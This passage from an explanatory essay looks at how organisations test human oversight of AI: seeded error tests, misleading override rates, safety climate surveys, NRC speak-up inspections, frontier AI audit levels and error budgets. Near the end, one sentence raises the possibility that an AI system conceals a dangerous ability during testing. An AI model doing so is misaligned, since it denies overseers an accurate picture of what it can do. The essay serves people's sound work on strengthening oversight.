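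Whistleblower protection has large gaps for people who oversee AI at ordinary deployers. SB 53 does not protect a Californian radiologist, because she does not work for a frontier developer, although the state's general whistleblower law and its rules for health workers might. In the EU, an overseer who lacks proper authority has no breach of Article 26 of the AI Act to report until that article applies, though a related problem might break product safety or data protection law.

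US federal law protects an AI worker who reports securities fraud much more clearly than one who reports a dangerous but legal product. The bill would narrow that difference. Unusually, it also treats a poor response to a danger as worth reporting in its own right.

Better laws would help, particularly for junior staff, but they cannot replace an internal procedure. Australia had a whistleblower law for public servants, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013, when Robodebt began, and the scheme still ran for more than four years. Legal protection usually matters after an employer has punished someone. A court may take years to decide whether that happened, and the worker may win compensation while the system keeps making the same mistake.

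Many useful concerns are too uncertain to count as reports of wrongdoing. A radiologist who has seen an AI tool miss three bleeds may not suspect that anyone has broken the law. She wants to know whether the tool has got worse, and somebody at the hospital has to check the other 300 scans to find out.

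## Testing whether oversight works in practice

An organisation that has trained its overseers, given them enough time and promised not to punish them still has to check whether they stop errors. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is easily misread.

### Why an override rate misleads

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs in a month. Overseers override 300 of them, and an independent audit later estimates that 400 were wrong. The manager might conclude that overseers caught three-quarters of the errors, but that would be true only if every override had replaced a wrong output. The same 300 overrides fit very different kinds of oversight:

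| | Every override is right | Overseers stop 30% of errors | Overseers override at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 300 | 120 | 12 |
| Errors that pass | 100 | 280 | 388 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 0 | 180 | 288 |

The manager can find out which column is closest to the truth by running a seeded error test, which places known errors among the ordinary outputs. Suppose overseers act on 15 of 50 known errors, or 30 per cent. If they stop real errors at the same rate, they stopped about 120 of the 400 and let 280 through, and their other 180 overrides overturned correct outputs. The final decisions would then include 460 mistakes, compared with 400 without oversight. Oversight would still reduce harm if missing an error were more than one and a half times as harmful as overturning a correct output, as it may well be for refusals of medical treatment.

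This estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, that overseers do not recognise them as tests, and that the auditors know which outputs were wrong. With only 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 per cent, which means overseers stopped between about 76 and 175 real errors. If overseers had stopped the same share of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to 24 to 37 per cent. The figure of 400 real errors is also uncertain. If the auditors found 20 errors in a random sample of 500 outputs, the real total could be anything from about 260 to 610.

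The manager can check the result by asking a second expert to decide the 300 overridden cases without seeing either earlier decision. If the expert agrees with about 120 of the overrides, the two methods give consistent results. If the expert agrees with 220, probably either the planted errors were harder to catch than the real ones or the audit missed some real errors.

Airport security has used a similar method for decades. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, and afterwards shows the screener whether they caught the fake. But good results on one kind of test may not carry over to another. In 2015 the American press reported leaked results from a government inspection in which undercover testers got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

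The best errors to plant are ones the system has made before, with the names and dates changed. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted errors and remove each one before it affects anyone. Overseers should know that tests take place, but not when. A manager who wants a flattering result can plant obvious errors or run the test in a quiet week, and staff who expect punishment for a poor score will warn each other about the test.

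Kasneci and Kasneci recommend tracking how many seeded errors reviewers detect, along with review times, overrides and escalations.

Regulators may accept weaker evidence than an empirical test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. An empirical test would measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them. Langer and colleagues think that checklists could certify oversight that does not work, and that empirical tests need time and expertise and may produce results that don't apply to other workplaces. They suggest combining the two, for example by adding an empirical test when the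 checklist gives an unclear result.

A seeded error test takes fairly little work. Reviewers need five hours to check 50 planted errors at six minutes each, although preparing the errors takes longer. The test works less well for unfairness, because nobody can plant an unfair decision until the organisation has agreed on what counts as unfair.

### Did overseers miss the error or let it pass?

Overseers could have let 35 of the 50 planted errors through because they missed them or because they noticed them and didn't act. Suppose someone from outside the organisation interviews the overseers in confidence soon after the test and learns that they had noticed 20 of the 35. The 15 they missed point to a problem with detection, such as poor training or too little time. The 20 they noticed but let stand point to a problem with authority or culture. They may have feared a reprimand, thought that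 nobody would listen, or had a target that discouraged overrides.

The overseers noticed 70 per cent of the errors and acted on 43 per cent of those they noticed. They would stop 70 per cent of errors if they acted on every one they already notice, but only 43 per cent if training enabled them to notice every error and nothing else changed. The manager should therefore find out what is discouraging overrides before buying another course.

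This conclusion depends on people remembering correctly and answering honestly. People who have seen the answer can easily believe they suspected it all along, and some overseers would rather say they had doubts than admit they saw nothing. Others may hide that they knowingly let an error pass. If overseers had actually missed five of the 20 errors they said they let stand, there would be 20 failures of detection and 15 of authority or culture. The sample is also small, so the share of noticed errors that overseers act on could be between about 28 and 59 per cent.

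The interviewer can use software logs to correct some of these answers. A reviewer who never opened the document that revealed the error is unlikely to have noticed it. The interviewer should also ask what the overseer expected to happen after an override. Someone who let an error stand because it seemed trivial, or because writing up an override takes 15 minutes, needs a different solution from someone who was afraid to override.

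### Other checks, and how they can hide problems

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can hide a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pause drill | Whether staff can stop the system, reach the safety lead and keep serving patients | Managers announce it in advance or choose the most confident shift |
| Time per review | Whether reviewers have time to open the evidence | A few long reviews raise the average |
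| Replies to past concerns | Whether anyone investigated and answered | The log omits spoken concerns, or counts a polite "thank you" as an answer |
| Confidential interviews | Why people stay silent | Managers pick the interviewees, or can guess who said what |
| Safety climate survey | Which teams think their managers put output first | The company average hides one frightened team, or unhappy staff do not reply |

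Most of these tricks leave traces. If nine reviews take 20 seconds each and a tenth takes 57 minutes, the average looks acceptable at six minutes, but the median is 20 seconds. To check whether the log of concerns is complete, an auditor can ask staff which problems they have raised and then look for those problems in the log, because the log alone would not show which ones are missing.

A pause drill should be unannounced and include an ambiguous sign of trouble that turns out to be harmless. The drill then tests both whether the stop button works and how managers respond when someone stops the system over a false alarm. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar practice called chaos engineering, in which technology companies deliberately cause failures in their live systems to rehearse recovery. They also recommend the premortem, where a team imagines that its project has failed and lists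 the likely reasons, so that people can voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. But they warn that these exercises become hazards if people believe the safety problem is solved.

### How well climate surveys predict accidents

Safety climate surveys have the longest research record of these checks. In a meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that groups with better climate scores later had fewer injuries. The correlation was -0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries between groups.

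The link was slightly stronger in the other direction. Past injuries predicted a group's climate score with a correlation of -0.29, presumably because people who have seen a colleague hurt think less of their employer's commitment to safety. Poor survey scores in a department with many accidents may therefore be an effect of the accidents as well as a cause.

The correlation between safety climate and later injuries also varied a lot between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated a range from -0.65 to 0.18, so in some places the survey may predict nothing. Its predictions were weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period. The most reliable questions were about management's commitment to safety, which had a correlation of -0.30 with later injuries and a much narrower range. Questions about how dangerous the job is made the link between past injuries and climate look stronger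 than it was, because a dangerous job can have a good safety climate. An AI deployer should similarly ask what managers do when someone objects, and put questions about the system's accuracy in a separate survey.

Injury records can also be misleading, because a workplace can record very few injuries when its employees are afraid to report them. A US government audit cited in the same meta-analysis suggested that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus.

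An earlier meta-analysis, *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), found that a group's shared view of safety was more closely linked to injuries than an individual's own view, which is a good reason to report climate scores by team. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) concluded that the path from climate to behaviour to accidents is less clear than commonly assumed, but still supported using surveys for diagnosis. That seems right, because a correlation of -0.24 can help an organisation decide which team to visit first but can't show that a team is safe.

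### Giving supervisors feedback on what they say

If safety climate depends on what supervisors seem to care about, changing their everyday conversations should improve it. Zohar and Polachek tested this in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (2014). They studied 26 supervisors at a heavy manufacturing company and gave feedback to a randomly chosen half.

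Students phoned seven to nine workers from each team at random times and asked whether their supervisor had seemed to care about safety, speed or teamwork when they last spoke. Each supervisor in the feedback group then saw the average answers as a simple bar chart and chose a target for each bar. The supervisors had two of these sessions, six weeks apart and 30 to 45 minutes long, with graduate students who had trained for about an hour.

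Workers in the feedback group soon heard more about safety and less about speed. Their safety climate scores rose from 3.32 to 3.93 out of 5, while those of the control group barely changed, from 3.19 to 3.29. Two outside safety consultants inspected every team before and after the intervention, without knowing which supervisors had received feedback. Their average rating rose from 6.01 to 7.79 out of 10 in the feedback group and fell from 6.23 to 6.09 in the control group.

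The inspections make this stronger evidence than a survey alone, because workers' opinions of their supervisors could not have influenced the inspection results. But the study covered one company, did not measure injuries and ended within two months of the intervention. One supervisor assigned to receive feedback refused because he was about to retire, so the researchers swapped his team with one from the control group. This slightly weakens the randomisation.

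In an earlier experiment, described in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) gave supervisors weekly feedback based on interviews with their workers and showed the same information to the supervisors' managers. In a later talk, Zohar (2016) said the results were safer behaviour in general and greater use of earplugs. Minor injuries also fell.

Few other researchers have tested such methods. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found one randomised trial, by Zohar, of an intervention to improve safety climate, and nine studies with weaker designs. It included no studies of interventions to change safety culture. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, counted only a handful of safety climate experiments, most of them aimed at supervisors.

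The effects in the factory were much larger than those of the emails to managers in the Sandoz/Novartis trial, possibly because the supervisors saw what their own workers had heard, which could be quite different from what the supervisors thought they had said. An insurer could copy the method at little cost. Someone outside the claims department could phone a few reviewers each month and ask whether their manager's last conversation with them was mostly about accuracy or about the backlog, then show the manager the combined answers.

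### How the US nuclear regulator checks whether staff speak up

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent decades assessing from outside whether workers at nuclear plants feel free to raise concerns. In a 1996 policy statement, it told plant owners to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff can report problems without fear of retaliation. Its regulations forbid owners to punish workers for raising safety concerns, and workers can take a concern straight to the agency.

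NRC inspectors have long interviewed staff as part of their regular checks on how a plant finds and fixes problems. They ask people whether they would report a safety problem, whom they would tell, and whether they know of anyone who suffered for reporting one. Inspectors can compare the answers with the plant's own records and with workers' complaints to the NRC. If many workers go to the NRC first, they may not trust the channels inside the plant.

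When the NRC thinks that staff are afraid to raise concerns, it can send the plant's owner a public "chilling effect letter" to ask how the owner will fix the problem. It sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority in March 2016, after concluding that control-room operators at the Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise concerns. The agency can also inspect again, press for an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture, and fine an owner for retaliation.

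The NRC went further at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where workers had complained of retaliation for years. In October 1996, with all three reactors shut down, the NRC ordered the owner to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent team to oversee it. The owner had to show progress before it could restart a reactor, which gave it a strong financial reason to listen to its staff. The first reactor restarted in 1998.

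This system has weaknesses. Workers who distrust their employer may not trust an inspector either, and the NRC's 2011 statement on safety culture sets expectations rather than binding rules. The details may also change, because the president ordered the agency in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations.

Article 26 of the AI Act does not set out a similar routine of interviews, but a deployer can borrow the NRC's questions and have an outsider ask them in each department separately. The Watts Bar letter concerned one group of staff, and an average for the whole plant could easily have hidden their fears.

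### Judging AI companies from outside

Outsiders have much less access to AI companies than NRC inspectors have to nuclear plants. Stelling and colleagues, whose evaluation first appeared in December 2025, assessed 12 companies using only their published safety frameworks. Eight of the companies scored 10 per cent or less for risk culture, meaning how far a framework makes attention to risk part of everyday work. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75 per cent, for commitments such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 per cent.

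Scores for encouraging staff to speak up varied more. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent, largely because they promised anonymous ways to report breaches. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent, OpenAI scored 25 per cent, and most of the rest scored 10 per cent or less.

A score based on published statements does not show whether a company acts on them. xAI received half marks for the tone set by its leaders, partly because it wrote in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security". Yet it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its test results, despite having committed to share them. Stelling and colleagues, who give this example themselves, also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework.

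Low scores still have some meaning, because an employee at a company that has never promised to protect people who report problems has less to appeal to if a manager retaliates. But the high scores do not show whether anyone at Anthropic or G42 has used the anonymous channel, or what happened to anyone who did.

To answer such questions, somebody has to go inside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed in January that independent auditors should examine the leading AI companies, including their internal decisions. They found that existing outside assessments concentrated on the models and comparatively rarely covered safety culture. Their proposal has four levels:

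| Level | Typical length | How auditors would examine the organisation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Documents and interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Decision records, escalation logs and interviews across several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Safety culture assessment, access to relevant internal messages and review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
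| 4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A formal assessment of safety culture appears only at the third level, which they thought might be feasible by early 2027 if companies and others invested heavily. Auditors at the second level could still learn much about culture by comparing what staff say in interviews with what the company's policies require. If the policy lets a safety team delay a launch but nobody can remember such a delay, the auditors should ask why.

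At the second level, auditors would assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They would need protection from commercial pressure, because a company that pays for its own audit may prefer a lenient auditor. The proposal suggests public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

### Can anyone install a safety culture?

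Many of these checks could become rituals. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, object to treating culture "like an operating system to be installed". They argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and influences which actions people see as possible and legitimate. A company can copy another's drills, surveys and reporting forms without copying the conditions that made them useful. It may become less safe if managers cite the new procedures as proof that they have dealt with the risk.

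They also argue that permission to object is not enough. When a junior pilot overrules a captain, the decision holds only if the airline has already accepted occasional small losses to avoid a disaster. If managers reconsider that trade-off each time, the most powerful person will usually win.

An organisation can change specific behaviour without first changing its whole culture. In Zohar and Polachek's experiment, workers worked more safely after two short conversations with each supervisor, and outside inspectors could see the difference. The workers may have cared only that their supervisor had stopped talking about speed all the time.

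Kroll and colleagues themselves supply another part of the reply, which comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline large technology companies use to keep their online services running. Each service has an "error budget". If the company promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a service has used up its budget, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Leaders can usually overrule the delay, but they have to accept a written review afterwards, which discourages them from doing it often.

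An AI deployer could set a similar budget for wrong decisions. Suppose the insurer decides before launch that no more than 2 per cent of final decisions may be wrong, and that it will not extend the system to new kinds of claim while the error rate is higher. The overseers in the earlier example let 280 errors pass and introduced 180 of their own, an error rate of 4.6 per cent, so the insurer would have to delay the expansion. A senior manager who wanted to go ahead anyway would have to sign the decision and explain it to the reviewers.

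Kroll and colleagues don't think that such rules remove the politics. Error budgets work because leaders agreed in advance to value reliability over the next launch, and because outages cost their companies money. An insurer may lose nothing when it wrongly refuses a claim, so its leaders have less reason to keep such an agreement unless a regulator or a court makes them. This seriously limits what any internal check can achieve, but the checks are still worth having because a manager who breaks a written limit is easier to hold responsible.

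### What carries over from surgery, aviation and factories

Most of the evidence on speaking up comes from work where people could see what was going wrong, such as the surgical experiment with medical students and Toyota's assembly lines. These findings are a good guide to the 20 planted errors that overseers noticed but let pass, because people who have seen a problem probably weigh their manager's reaction in much the same way in any industry. They are of little use for understanding the 15 errors that nobody noticed. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that AI failures often stay hidden because they look plausible and resemble ordinary work.

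Factory workers and pilots can themselves be hurt by the hazards they ignore, but when a claims reviewer lets an error pass, the patient suffers and the reviewer may never hear about it. The climate studies mostly counted injuries at work, so they do not show whether a good climate protects people outside the organisation. A claims team could like its manager and feel safe while still approving wrongful refusals.

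The insurer could compare each team's climate survey score with its results on seeded error tests. But it would need roughly 130 teams for a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the one between climate scores and injuries, and few deployers have that many. A mismatch is still worth investigating when there are only a few teams. If a team has excellent climate scores but lets through most of the errors it notices, either its members did not answer the survey honestly or something other than fear is stopping them from acting on those errors.

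AI systems also change faster than factories do. Zohar and Polachek's two surveys were seven months apart, during which an AI supplier might replace its model several times. Reviewers who trust their manager will probably still do so after an update, but what they know about the system's typical errors may be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings could become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest periodic reviews of slower-moving matters such as governance and culture. A deployer could similarly repeat its seeded error test after every major update and its interviews once a year.

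The differences may be more serious for the most powerful systems. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved their safety gradually by learning from accidents, whereas some harms from advanced AI could be global or irreversible. Unlike a faulty valve, an AI system might also conceal a dangerous ability during testing. Kroll and colleagues, who think traditional safety methods still apply, reply that complex machines and software have always surprised their makers. Their argument is convincing for hospitals and insurers, which make many small mistakes and can correct most of them. It is weaker for a company whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe, because that company can't rely on accidents to learn which warnings to take seriously.

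Human oversight of AI is easier to test than surgery in one respect, because an insurer can give its reviewers 50 altered claims in an ordinary week without endangering anyone. But it can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. The quarterly audits, in which a second clinician reassesses a sample of claims from scratch, are more likely to reveal new kinds of error.
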